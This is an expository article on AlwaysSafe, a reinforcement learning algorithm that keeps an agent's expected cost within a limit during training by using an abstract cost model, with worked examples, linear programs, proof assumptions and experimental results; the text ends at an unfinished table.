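# AlwaysSafe: reinforcement learning that keeps to a cost limit during training

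## Learning under a limit on expected cost

AlwaysSafe is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to make better decisions by trial and error. It keeps the agent's expected cost within a fixed limit both during and after training. This guarantee requires a small, correct model of whatever in the environment determines the cost. Someone must supply that model before training starts, and the agent learns the rest. Thiago Simão, Nils Jansen and Matthijs Spaan (2021) introduced the algorithm in *AlwaysSafe*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, and Simão (2023) extended it in a doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

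### Reward, cost and the limit

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent usually looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In Simão's example, an autonomous vehicle rewarded for short journeys could end up driving dangerously fast, but one that drives too slowly fails to deliver its passenger on time. A designer could try to include safety in the reward, but would then have to guess how much reward to subtract for each unit of danger.

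A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a distribution μ over starting states. Each action earns a reward R(s, a) and, separately, incurs a cost C(s, a), both between 0 and 1 in the basic definition. An episode lasts H steps, the horizon. The last ingredient is the cost limit ĉ. Writing V_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode, and V_C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is to

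maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ ĉ.

The policy may depend on the time step as well as the state, since the best action with one step left can differ from the best action with ten. A policy is safe if its expected total cost is at most ĉ, and running an unsafe policy is a constraint violation.

A limit on expected cost guarantees less than the word "safe" suggests, because it applies to the average over episodes and not to each episode. Suppose ĉ = 0.1 and the only possible cost is from an accident that costs 1 and happens at most once per episode. A policy that causes the accident in one episode out of ten meets the limit exactly, so over 5,000 episodes the agent would have about 500 accidents without violating the constraint. An unsafe policy can also finish an episode at no cost by chance, and that episode still counts as a violation because the policy's expected cost is above the limit.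 If a one-in-ten chance of an accident is unacceptable, the designer has to lower ĉ. When ĉ = 0, a policy that meets the limit never incurs a cost, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. Simão uses this setting in a small taxi problem, where it means that the taxi never runs out of fuel.

### Learning where mistakes count

Whether violations during training matter depends on where the training happens. Reinforcement learning became known through its results in Atari games, board games and simulated robots, where, as Simão observes, trial and error harms nobody. If an agent trains in a perfect simulator and only its final policy is used in the real world, then only that policy has to respect the limit.

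Simulators are rarely perfect, though. Building one takes meticulous engineering, and small inaccuracies can turn into losses once the policy runs on the real system. The agent can instead learn on the real system from the start, which Simão and colleagues call the "true setting". Every interaction then costs money (an electric vehicle needs power and maintenance), and some end in a collision. Learning algorithms can need millions of interactions to find a good policy, so the chance of an accident adds up. The limit on expected cost therefore has to hold for every policy that the agent runs, including those from the first episodes, which are based on little data.

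### Two kinds of regret

To compare learning algorithms, researchers add up how far each episode's policy falls short of some standard. The total is the algorithm's regret. A CMDP calls for two such totals. If πₖ is the policy in episode k and π* is the best safe policy, then over K episodes

reward regret = Σₖ max{V_R(π*) − V_R(πₖ), 0}

constraint violation regret = Σₖ max{V_C(πₖ) − ĉ, 0}.

The "max" in each formula, known as taking the positive part, prevents low-cost episodes from offsetting violations in other episodes. Suppose ĉ = 0.1 and there are two episodes, the first with an expected cost of 0.2 and the second with an expected cost of 0. A plain sum of the differences gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. With the positive part, the total is 0.1, and later episodes cannot reduce it. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, say the weaker, signed sum allows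 "cancellation of errors". Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, adopt the stronger measure so that strictly safe policies in later episodes cannot make up for large violations in early ones.

The reward regret uses the positive part because an unsafe policy can earn more reward than the best safe one. Without the positive part, an algorithm could break the cost limit in some episodes and use the extra reward to offset episodes in which it performed badly.

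AlwaysSafe is designed to have zero constraint violation regret with high probability. Recent papers call this requirement a hard constraint. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, define it as requiring a high probability that all limits on expected cost are met in all episodes. Because the limits apply to expected cost, the actual cost of an individual episode can still exceed them.

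### A two-step example

Simão and colleagues use a problem small enough to solve by hand. An episode has two steps. The first action makes no difference: whatever the agent does, it moves to state s10 with probability p and to state s11 with probability 1 − p. In the second step it chooses between actions a and b, with these consequences:

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| s10 | reward 1, cost 1 | reward 0, cost 0 |
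| s11 | reward 0, cost 1 | reward 1, cost 0 |

In their experiments p = 0.9 and ĉ = 0.1, so the agent mostly lands in the state where reward comes at a cost.

In s11, action b earns the reward without incurring any cost, so the best policy always takes it, and only s10 can add cost. If the agent takes a in s10 with probability q, its expected cost is p·q, which must satisfy p·q ≤ ĉ. Reward rises with q, so the agent should make q as large as the limit allows, which is q = ĉ/p = 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111. If p were at or below ĉ, the agent could take a every time. The expected reward is 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.1 from s10 plus 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from s11, for a total of 0.2.

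Without the limit, the agent would always take a in s10 and earn a reward of 1, at an expected cost of 0.9. If it had to pick one fixed action in each state, the only safe choice in s10 would be b, for a total reward of 0.1. Randomising its choice doubles that to 0.2. In CMDPs, the best safe policy often has to mix actions so that its expected cost exactly equals the limit.

### Planning with a linear program

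When the model of an ordinary Markov decision process, without a cost limit, is known, a standard way to compute the best policy is to start at the last step, pick the best action in each state, and work backwards. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that this does not work for CMDPs. In the example, how often a is acceptable in s10 depends on how often the agent gets there and how much cost it incurs elsewhere, so it can't be determined from s10 alone.

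The usual remedy is to stop choosing actions directly and choose occupancies. The occupancy yₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of occupancies, so the planning problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

maximise Σ yₜ(s, a) R(s, a) subject to Σ yₜ(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ ĉ,

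where both sums run over all states, actions and steps. Further constraints make sure that the numbers describe something an agent could really do. Occupancies cannot be negative. At step 1, the occupancies of each state add up to its starting probability μ(s). At every later step, the total for a state must equal the flow into it from the step before, which is the sum of yₜ₋₁(s°, a°) P(s | s°, a°) over all previous states s° and actions a°.

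In the example, the solution's occupancies for the second step are 0.1 for (s10, a), 0.8 for (s10, b), 0 for (s11, a) and 0.1 for (s11, b). The cost is 0.1, equal to the limit, and the reward is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The policy's probability for each action is its occupancy divided by the total for that state, so in s10 the probability of a is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.111, as before.

### OptCMDP and its uncertainty set

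All of this assumes that the agent knows P, R and C. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience. OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that AlwaysSafe builds on, does so with no prior knowledge of the CMDP.

Before each episode, OptCMDP computes estimates from its counts of past events and puts an interval around each estimate. The models that fit inside all the intervals form the uncertainty set, Ξ. The intervals are wide enough for Ξ to contain the true CMDP with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. OptCMDP then searches for the policy and the model in Ξ that together give the highest expected reward, subject to the cost limit *in that model*. The agent runs the policy for one episode, and the new data narrow the intervals for the next.

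This is "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a common approach to exploration. An optimistic estimate of an unexplored action either proves right and earns the agent reward, or proves wrong and helps the agent make a better estimate next time. OptCMDP sets every reward to the top of its interval and every cost to the bottom, and lets the transition probabilities take any values within theirs. The problem remains a linear program, but two inequalities replace the equation that ties the flow between two states to the known P, keeping that flow between its lowest and highest plausible values.

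As long as Ξ contains the true model, every policy that is really safe remains available to the search, the best one included. So the limit never shuts out the policy that the agent is looking for. Efroni and colleagues use this kind of optimism to bound both regrets, with the positive part, by terms of order √(S𝒩H⁴K), up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and 𝒩 the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. (Bura and colleagues restate the bound as S√(AH⁴K), which makes its dependence on A, the number of actions, explicit.)

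Safety depends on how the total violation grows with K. If the total is of order √K, the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing and allows substantial violations even when K is small. The two-step example has H = 2, two possible successors and, as Simão and colleagues draw it, six states. For 5,000 episodes, leaving constants and logarithms aside, the formula of Efroni and colleagues gives a total of about 980, or 0.2 per episode, where the limit itself is 0.1. This is an upper bound, and the real figure may be far lower. Efroni and colleagues aimed to keep cumulative violations small, not to prevent them. A more recent algorithm, in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), keeps the total constant up to logarithmic factors once K is large enough, though its bound on reward regret grows faster,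 as K^(5/6).

### How optimism breaks the limit

OptCMDP checks the cost limit in the optimistic model but runs the policy in the real one. Two kinds of optimism push the real cost above the limit.

An action that the agent has never tried has an estimated cost of zero. Subtracting the width of the interval makes its optimistic cost zero or less, so the limit doesn't restrain the action. Bura and colleagues use an interval of width √(L′/n) for an action tried n times, with L′ = 2 log(6SAHK/δ). For the two-step problem with K = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, L′ is about 33. The agent would have to take action a in s10, and incur the cost of 1, about 33 times before the action's optimistic cost rose above zero. Until then, a policy that always takes a in s10 passes the check, even though its true expected cost is 0.9, nine times the limit. After 132 tries the optimistic cost is still only 0.5, which lets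 the agent take a at least twice as often as it should.

Optimism about transitions does damage even when the agent knows every cost exactly. Simão and colleagues show this with the same example. Suppose the agent's estimate of p happens to be perfect, but with an interval of width e on either side. The optimistic choice is the lowest plausible value, p − e, because it makes the costly state s10 look rarer and the free reward in s11 more common. The agent then takes a in s10 with probability ĉ/(p − e), which is more than ĉ/p. With p = 0.9 and ĉ = 0.1 the arithmetic runs as follows:

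| Uncertainty e | Optimistic p | Probability of a in s10 | True expected cost | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

In the first three rows, the agent breaks the limit and earns more than the best safe policy. The positive part keeps this surplus out of the reward regret. More data shrink the violation but never quite remove it. Even when the confidence interval contains the true p, its lower end is at or below p, so the resulting policy costs at least ĉ and is unsafe unless p lies exactly at the lower end.

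Replacing optimism about cost with pessimism would make the agent overestimate cost rather than underestimate it. But an agent that knows nothing about costs or transitions has no policy it can certify as safe, so it needs prior knowledge to collect its first data safely. Most of the zero-violation methods that Zuo and Stradi compare require a policy already known to stay strictly below the limit. AlwaysSafe requires an abstract model, a smaller CMDP that leaves out everything irrelevant to cost.

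## The abstract safety model and the policies computed from it

Often, much of a state description matters only for reward. Simão and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that overheats if it moves too many times in a row. The risk depends on how often the motor ran in the last hour, not on the arm's target location. An engineer who understands the motor could write a small model of the heating and leave the robot to learn the rest.

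AlwaysSafe computes its policies in the full model and uses the small abstract model to control their cost. Most earlier work on abstraction instead computes a policy in the small model and then runs it in the full one.

### When states can share a group

An abstraction is a function φ that assigns every state s of the ground model (the full CMDP) to an abstract state φ(s). Ground states with the same abstract state form a group. The abstraction is cost-model-irrelevant if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

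C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a)

Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a) for every group, with both sums over the states s′ in that group.

Grouped states must have the same costs and the same chances of moving to each group. They may differ in their rewards and in which member of the next group they lead to. The definition adapts an older type of abstraction by replacing rewards with costs. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes the older type as preserving the one-step model.

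In the two-step example, a state s_xy has two variables: x counts the steps taken, and y distinguishes s10 from s11. Dropping y puts s10 and s11 in one group. In both states, action a costs 1, action b costs 0, and both actions lead to the same final group. The rewards in s10 and s11 are opposite, but the definition ignores rewards. The abstract model therefore has three states instead of six, and the agent passes through them in a fixed order. The unknown probability p no longer appears because it only affects whether the agent reaches s10 or s11.

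States in the same group have the same costs and the same probabilities of moving to each group, so the abstract costs C̄ and abstract transition probabilities P̄ can be taken from any state in the group. If the states differed, the designer would have to average over them. The right weights would depend on how often the agent visits each state, so they would change as the policy changes during training. The abstract reward does need such weights, but AlwaysSafe never uses that reward.

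A policy that sees only the abstract state has the same expected cost in both models. It treats all states in a group alike, so the probability of being in each group, and therefore the expected cost, develops in the same way in both. If a policy distinguishes between states in the same group, its expected cost may differ between the models.

### Keeping the ancestors of the cost

To find a suitable grouping, Simão and colleagues use factored CMDPs, in which several variables X₁, X₂, … make up the state. Each variable's next value depends on the action and on a limited set of current variables, called its parents. The probability of the next state is a product with one factor per variable:

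P(s′ | s, a) = Π P(s′[Xᵢ] | s[Pa(Xᵢ)], a),

where s[Xᵢ] is the value of Xᵢ in state s and Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents of Xᵢ, which may differ between actions.

The construction starts with the variables in the cost function. It adds their parents under any action, then the parents of those, and continues until there are no new variables to add. The designer keeps only these variables, the ancestors of the cost, and their values make up the abstract state.

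Suppose the robot incurs a cost whenever its motor is too hot. The next temperature depends on the current temperature, the action and whether a fan is running. The fan cuts out when the battery is low, and the battery's next charge depends on its current charge and the action. The construction starts with temperature, then adds the fan and then the battery. It leaves out the target location because none of these variables depend on it. If the target can take 100 values, leaving it out makes the model 100 times smaller.

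Including only the direct parents would not be enough. A model with only temperature and fan would group together two states in which the motor is equally warm and the fan is running, even if the battery is full in one and nearly empty in the other. With the nearly empty battery, the fan stops at the next step and the motor heats up one step later. The two states have different chances of moving to the groups where the fan is off, so the abstraction isn't cost-model-irrelevant. A policy that meets the limit in such a model could still overheat the real motor.

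Simão and colleagues prove that keeping all the ancestors always works. States in the same group have the same cost because the cost function uses only variables that the abstraction keeps. The chance of reaching a group is a sum over every possible value of the dropped variables. The dropped variables' factors add up to 1, which leaves one factor for each kept variable. These factors depend only on the kept variables' parents, which are also kept, so two states in the same group have the same chance of reaching any group. This last step would fail if a kept variable had a dropped parent, as the fan does in the smaller model.

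A variable can influence what the agent does and still be irrelevant to the cost model. In the taxi problem, a passenger's position affects where a good driver goes, but Simão and colleagues point out that the driver can avoid running out of fuel without knowing that position. The passenger affects the fuel only through the taxi's actions, and the abstract model already covers the effect of every action. Their abstract model keeps the taxi's location and fuel and drops the passenger's location and destination.

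The number of variables the designer can drop depends on the problem. If every variable is an ancestor of the cost, the abstract model has the same states as the ground model. The designer then has to supply all the transition probabilities and costs, and the agent has only the rewards to learn. If the cost depends only on the action, the abstract model has a single state. In a three-state problem that Simão and colleagues use, for example, moving costs 1 and staying costs 0 in every state. An episode has six steps and the cost limit is 3, so the agent may make three moves per episode on average. A policy that moves with probability one half at every step meets this limit even if the agent does not know where its moves lead.

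The construction doesn't always give the smallest model, because it keeps or drops whole variables. Suppose the cost depends only on whether two switches are in the same position, and each action flips one particular switch or neither. Both switches are ancestors, so the model has four abstract states, but two ("same" and "different") would be enough. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that takes any initial grouping of states and splits it only as far as needed for states in the same group to have equal probabilities of moving to each group under each action. A designer could run it on the abstract model, where the transition probabilities are known, starting from groups of states with equal costs.

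### The main linear program

AlwaysSafe plans with two sets of occupancies. The ground occupancies yₜ(s, a) are those of OptCMDP, and the abstract occupancies zₜ(s̄, a) are the same thing for an abstract state s̄. The objective is also OptCMDP's, with optimistic rewards:

maximise Σ yₜ(s, a) [R̂(s, a) + e_R(s, a)],

where R̂ is the estimated reward and e_R the width of its confidence interval. The constraints on the ground occupancies are OptCMDP's too, so they may follow any transition function in the uncertainty set Ξ. In terms of the flow xₜ(s, a, s′), the probability that the agent is in s at step t, takes a and moves to s′, this means

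[P̂(s′ | s, a) − e_P] yₜ(s, a) ≤ xₜ(s, a, s′) ≤ [P̂(s′ | s, a) + e_P] yₜ(s, a),

where P̂ is the estimated probability and e_P the width of its interval for that transition. Three constraints then bring in the abstract model:

zₜ(s̄, a) = Σ yₜ(s, a), summed over the states s in group s̄

Σ zₜ(s̄, a) = Σ P̄(s̄ | s̄°, a°) zₜ₋₁(s̄°, a°), summed over a on the left and over all previous s̄° and a° on the right

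Σ zₜ(s̄, a) C̄(s̄, a) ≤ ĉ, summed over all abstract states, actions and steps.

The first constraint links the two sets of occupancies, the second makes the flow between groups follow the known abstract transitions, and the third is the cost limit. If the agent knew the ground transitions, the second constraint would be redundant, because the ground flow would already determine the flow between groups.

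These constraints remove much of the optimism that makes OptCMDP unsafe. The costs are exact, so the program no longer treats an untried action as having no cost. It also can't choose transitions that understate the probability of reaching a costly group. It can still be optimistic about which member of a group the agent will reach, since the abstract model has no information about that. In the two-step example, optimism about this probability, p, is enough to break the cost limit.

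### The abstract and ground policies

A solution of the program gives two policies:

π_A(a | s, t) = zₜ(φ(s), a) / Σ zₜ(φ(s), a′)

π_G(a | s, t) = yₜ(s, a) / Σ yₜ(s, a′),

where the sums run over all actions a′. The abstract policy π_A behaves identically in all states of a group, while the ground policy π_G can use every variable. Since z is a sum of y's, π_A is an average of π_G's choices within each group, weighted by how often the optimistic model visits each state.

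Suppose that, in the two-step example with ĉ = 0.1 and a true p of 0.9, the agent's data place p between 0.8 and 1.0. The figures below come from solving the programs by hand with the rewards treated as known, not from experiments. Like OptCMDP, the program sets p to the lowest plausible value, 0.8. In the second step, it gives occupancy 0.1 to action a in s10, 0.7 to b in s10 and 0.2 to b in s11.

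Summing over the middle group gives z = 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b, so the abstract policy takes a with probability 0.1 in both s10 and s11. Its expected cost is 0.1 whatever p is, because a has cost 1 in either state. Its true expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.2 for the best safe policy. More data about p wouldn't help, because π_A uses the same action probabilities in the state where a earns the reward and the state where b does.

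The ground policy, π_G, is the one that OptCMDP would run with the same interval and known costs. It takes a in s10 with probability 0.125, and its true expected cost of 0.1125 violates the limit. AbsOptCMDP, the algorithm that runs π_G in every episode, has no safety guarantee, but Simão and colleagues conjecture that its reward regret has a bound like OptCMDP's.

π_A isn't always the best policy that ignores the dropped variables, either. If p were exactly 0.3, and the agent knew it, the program would still give z = 0.1 for action a, and π_A would earn 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. Always taking b would earn 0.7 at no cost. The program chooses z to suit a policy that takes a only in s10, and the averaging spreads some of that choice to s11, where it earns nothing.

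### Running the ground policy only after a test

To get beyond π_A's reward, the agent has to run ground policies, but only when it can tell that they are safe. The combined policy π_T applies a worst-case test:

run π_G if the maximum of V_C(π_G) over all transition functions in Ξ is at most ĉ; otherwise run π_A.

A second linear program computes this maximum. It keeps the ground flow constraints and the link between y and z, but turns the objective round and looks for the highest expected cost, Σ zₜ(s̄, a) C̄(s̄, a). The policy is now fixed, so the program has to respect its action probabilities:

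yₜ(s, a) = π_G(a | s, t) Σ yₜ(s, a′).

Only the transitions are left to choose, and the program picks the ones that make π_G most expensive.

In the example, the worst case is p = 1.0, where π_G has a cost of 0.125. π_G fails the test, so the agent runs π_A. More data won't change the outcome. If the data place p between p_low and p_high, π_G takes a in s10 with probability ĉ/p_low (or always, if p_low is below ĉ), and its cost at p_high exceeds ĉ. So π_G fails the test unless p_low equals p_high.

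Simão and colleagues expect this problem whenever the best policy's cost is close to the limit. They mention that the test could accept costs up to ĉ + ε for some small ε, which would make the algorithm only approximately safe. In the example, ε would have to be at least 0.025, a quarter of the limit. They prefer to make the ground policy more cautious until it passes the original test.

### Constraint tightening

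The policy π_α comes from a search over stricter limits. The main program plans with βĉ in place of ĉ, where β starts at 1, and the test checks the resulting ground policy against the real limit ĉ. If the policy fails with a worst-case cost of V_max, the search lowers β:

β ← β − α (V_max − ĉ)/ĉ.

The step size α controls how much β changes in response to the excess. Because this update needs the size of the excess, Simão and colleagues compute the full worst-case cost, although checking whether the cost exceeds the limit under any model in Ξ would take less computation. The search ends when a ground policy passes. If the limit becomes so low that the main program has no solution, the agent falls back on π_A and continues collecting data. The thesis adds a lower bound on β that also triggers the fallback.

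In the example, planning with βĉ gives a ground policy that takes a in s10 with probability 0.1β/0.8 = 0.125β. Its worst-case cost, at p = 1.0, is also 0.125β, so any β up to 0.8 keeps the cost within the limit ĉ. At β = 0.8 the agent takes a in s10 with probability 0.1, as π_A does, but never takes a needlessly in s11. The true expected cost is 0.09 and the expected reward is 0.19.

Whether the search finds this value depends on α. With α = 1, the first failure lowers β by (0.125 − 0.1)/0.1 = 0.25. The next policy, at β = 0.75, passes, so the search stops slightly below the best value. With α = 0.5, the setting Simão and colleagues use in their experiments, β goes from 1 to 0.875, 0.828, 0.811 and so on. Each update removes 62.5% of the remaining distance to 0.8, so in exact arithmetic β approaches 0.8 from above but never reaches it. The search therefore stops only if the test has a numerical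 tolerance. If the test allows an excess of one millionth, the search stops after 11 updates.

| Policy | Probability of a in s10 | Probability of a in s11 | True expected cost | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_A (and π_T) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| π_G | 0.125 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| π_α with α = 1 | 0.094 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.184 |
| π_α with α = 0.5 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.190 |
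| Best safe policy | 0.111 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

If the intervals are much wider, the agent falls back to π_A. For example, if the data placed p between 0.2 and 1.0, the first ground policy would take a in s10 half the time, at a worst-case cost of 0.5. With α = 0.5, the update would lower β by 2, to −1. No policy has a negative expected cost, so the agent would run π_A. With narrower intervals, π_α comes close to the best safe policy. For p between 0.89 and 0.91, β can be as high as 0.89/0.91 ≈ 0.978, and the reward rises to about 0.199. Unlike π_T, π_α improves as the data accumulate.

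The test can be stricter than safety requires, because the worst-case program omits the constraint that flow between groups must follow the known abstract transitions. Its solution may therefore use a transition function that contradicts the abstract model. Suppose the abstract model gives a probability of exactly 0.5 of entering a costly group, while the agent's data allow anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A policy that takes an action of cost 1 there with probability 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.1, which is exactly the limit. The test uses 0.7, computes a cost of 0.14 and rejects the policy. Constraint tightening would then lower β to about 0.71, reducing reward without improving safety. The missing constraint is linear and the true model satisfies it, so adding it would make the test less strict without making it unsafe.

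The flow constraints also allow the program to use a different transition function at each step of the episode, although the real one stays the same. This too can only raise the worst-case cost, so it can reduce the agent's reward but can't cause an unsafe policy to be accepted.

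## What the safety proof assumes and what the experiments show

Simão and colleagues prove that AlwaysSafe keeps to the cost limit throughout training. Their proof uses three assumptions, though not all three for every policy. They assume that the abstraction preserves the expected cost of any policy that sees only the abstract state, that the abstract model is exact, and that the uncertainty set Ξ contains the true transition function with probability at least 1 − δ.

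### From the premises to zero violations

The abstract policy π_A stays within the cost limit ĉ even if Ξ doesn't contain the true model. The main linear program keeps the total cost of the abstract occupancies to at most ĉ, and π_A reproduces those occupancies in the abstract model. Since the abstraction preserves the policy's expected cost, that cost is at most ĉ in the ground model too. This is Theorem 4.1 of the paper, which also assumes that Ξ contains the true model, but the cost bound doesn't depend on that assumption. The assumption only ensures that the program has a solution, because if the true model is in Ξ and some policy is safe, that policy's occupancies satisfy every constraint.

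A ground policy, whether π_T or π_α, runs only if it passes the worst-case test, so its true expected cost is at most ĉ whenever Ξ contains the true transition function.

The test uses the abstract model's costs but not its transition probabilities, so errors in those probabilities can't get an unsafe ground policy through.

| Premise | Does π_A need it? | Does a tested ground policy need it? |
|---|---|---|
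| The abstract costs are right for every state in a group | yes | yes |
| The abstract transition probabilities are right for every state in a group | yes | no |
| Ξ contains the true transition function | no | yes |

Both π_T and π_α sometimes run π_A and sometimes a ground policy, so proving them safe requires everything in the table. By Theorem 4.4, AlwaysSafe has zero constraint violation regret with probability at least 1 − δ, whether it uses π_A, π_T or π_α.

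For this to cover a whole training run, Ξ must contain the true model in every episode at once. A separate 95% guarantee for each of 5,000 episodes would still allow 250 violations on average. The intervals of Efroni and colleagues hold for all episodes together. For a transition with estimated probability P̂, after n trials of the action, the interval extends on either side by

2√(P̂(1 − P̂)L/n) + 14L/(3n), where L = ln(6SAHK/δ).

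The logarithm L grows with the number of episodes K, so a guarantee for a longer run requires wider intervals.

### When the abstract model is wrong

Both linear programs take their costs from the abstract model. The agent observes real costs in every episode, but the algorithm never uses them to correct the model.

Suppose that, in the two-step example, action b in s11 really costs 1 and the expert who wrote the model missed this. π_A still takes a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9 in both states. Its expected cost in s10 is 0.1, as planned, but its cost in s11 is now 1 whichever action it takes. The expected total is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, against a limit of 0.1. The policy that looks best under the faulty model has a true expected cost of 0.2. If the agent knew p exactly, that policy would pass the worst-case test, which uses the same faulty costs. Always taking b in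 s10 would bring the expected total down to exactly 0.1 and so meet the limit, but nothing in the algorithm directs it to look for such a policy.

The error would be easy to spot in the data. Under π_A, the agent takes b in s11 in 9% of episodes, so it would incur the unexpected cost about 450 times in 5,000 episodes. A designer could add a check that stops training when an observed cost contradicts the model. Wrong transition probabilities are more likely to cause a visible failure, because the main program must satisfy both the abstract transitions and the intervals from the data, and it may have no solution if the two conflict.

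If the errors are small and the designer can bound them, a safety margin can restore the guarantee. When the cost of each step is off by at most ε, the expected total cost over H steps is off by at most Hε, so the agent can plan and test with a limit of ĉ − Hε. For H = 15, ĉ = 2 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 1.85.

Errors in the abstract transitions need a larger margin, because a wrong prediction early in an episode affects every later step. If the model's probability of moving to any given set of groups is off by at most η, and no step costs more than 1, then π_A's expected cost can be off by up to a further ηH(H − 1)/2. With H = 15 and η = 0.01, this is 1.05, more than half of a limit of 2. No margin would help with the overlooked cost in s11, where ε = 1 and Hε is twenty times the limit.

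Simão and colleagues leave approximate abstract models to future work. They believe the algorithms would still be useful with a partly known model, but neither their theorems nor their experiments cover that case.

### What the theorem says about reward

Theorem 4.4 does not bound lost reward. An agent that always ran π_A would satisfy the theorem but lose 0.02 of reward per episode in the two-step example. Simão and colleagues suggest a bound on reward regret only as a conjecture for π_G, a policy that can break the cost limit. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists AlwaysSafe's constraint violation as zero and its regret as unknown. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves both guarantees under a different assumption, that the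 agent knows a strictly safe policy in advance. Such an agent has zero violation with high probability and a reward regret of order √K, up to logarithmic factors.

Simão and colleagues also conclude from experiments with π_α, without a proof, that AlwaysSafe eventually reaches the optimal policy. The regret proof for OptCMDP doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes the search can always choose the best safe policy, and tightening the limit to βĉ can exclude that policy.

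Convergence is easy to show by hand in the two-step example. The best ground policy that passes the test takes a in s10 with probability ĉ/p_high, where p_high is the highest plausible value of p. Every episode provides data about p, so p_high approaches p and the policy approaches the best safe policy. In a larger problem, the agent would also have to keep visiting the states that matter, and there is no proof that it does.

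### Five small problems

The paper reports experiments on three problems, and the thesis adds the taxi and the cost chain. All results are averages over 100 runs.

| Problem | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Episodes | What the abstract model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CMDP | 6 | 3 | 100 | the whole state |
| Factored CMDP | 2 | 0.1 | 5,000 | the variable y |
| Cliff walking | 15 | 2 | 5,000 | nothing |
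| Taxi with fuel | 6 | 0 | 5,000 | the passenger's location and destination |
| Cost chain | 21 | 0.5 | 10,000 | the variable y |

The factored CMDP is the two-step example with p = 0.9. The simple CMDP is the three-state problem in which only moving has a cost. The reward for moving is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the state.

Simão and colleagues compared π_A, π_T and π_α (with α = 0.5) with OptCMDP and with AbsOptCMDP, which runs π_G without a test. They also tried π_T with a limit fixed at 0.9ĉ. In the thesis, Simão added an algorithm that plans as if the estimated transition probabilities were exact, and Q-learning, a classic method that ignores the cost limit.

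### Intervals too narrow for the theorem

In the experiments, Simão and colleagues replaced the confidence intervals that the proof requires with tighter ones that do not depend on δ. For transitions, the new interval extends by 1/n + √(P̂(1 − P̂)/n) on either side of the estimate. If the agent has tried an action 100 times in the two-step problem and estimates p at 0.9, the interval extends by 0.04. The interval of Efroni and colleagues, with δ = 0.05 and K = 5,000, extends by 1.01, so it rules out no value of p.

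For large n, the experimental interval is about one standard error on either side of the estimate. Such an interval misses the true value about a third of the time, so the theorem's third premise does not hold with high probability in the experiments. This does not affect the safety of π_A, which doesn't depend on Ξ. Theorem 4.4 does not apply to the results for π_T and π_α, which show how the algorithm behaves with these narrower intervals.

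The resulting violations would probably be small. After 5,000 trials, one standard error is 0.004. If the true p were that far above the interval's upper end, a policy that barely passed the test would have an expected cost of about 0.1004 instead of 0.1. Such violations might not show in the plots, which average expected costs over 100 runs, because some runs can slightly exceed the limit while the average stays below it.

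Narrow intervals also speed up learning. In the two-step problem, π_T with the limit of 0.9ĉ switched from π_A to the ground policy after about 500 episodes. With the theoretical intervals, it would probably not have switched. Even if all 5,000 episodes contributed to a single estimate of p and that estimate were exactly 0.9, the ground policy's worst-case cost would still be 0.1005, just over the limit.

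### Where the ground policy was worth having

In the simple and factored CMDPs, every version of AlwaysSafe kept its average expected cost within the limit, but only π_α also reached the best safe reward. π_T kept running π_A because its ground policy never passed the test. With the limit of 0.9ĉ, the ground policy did pass in the factored CMDP, but the lower limit kept π_T from reaching the best reward.

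In the simple CMDP, OptCMDP got more reward than the best safe policy by exceeding the cost limit. AbsOptCMDP has no safety guarantee. It exceeded the limit in the factored CMDP, as expected from the hand calculation for π_G, but reached the optimum in the simple CMDP without a violation.

π_α had a weakness in the early episodes of the simple CMDP. Staying put costs nothing, so the main program has a solution however low the limit goes. The search therefore kept lowering β until it found a ground policy that passed, and that policy hardly moved. π_A would have earned more. The lower bound on β in Simão's thesis avoids this by making the agent fall back on π_A sooner. A bound of 0 gives the original π_α, and a bound of 1 gives π_A in every episode.

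Simão tried 20 values of the bound, over 300 episodes of the simple CMDP and 10,000 of the factored CMDP. None of them led to a visible violation. Read together with the text, the values marked on the plots give these totals for reward regret:

| Problem | No lower bound | Best lower bound | π_A in every episode |
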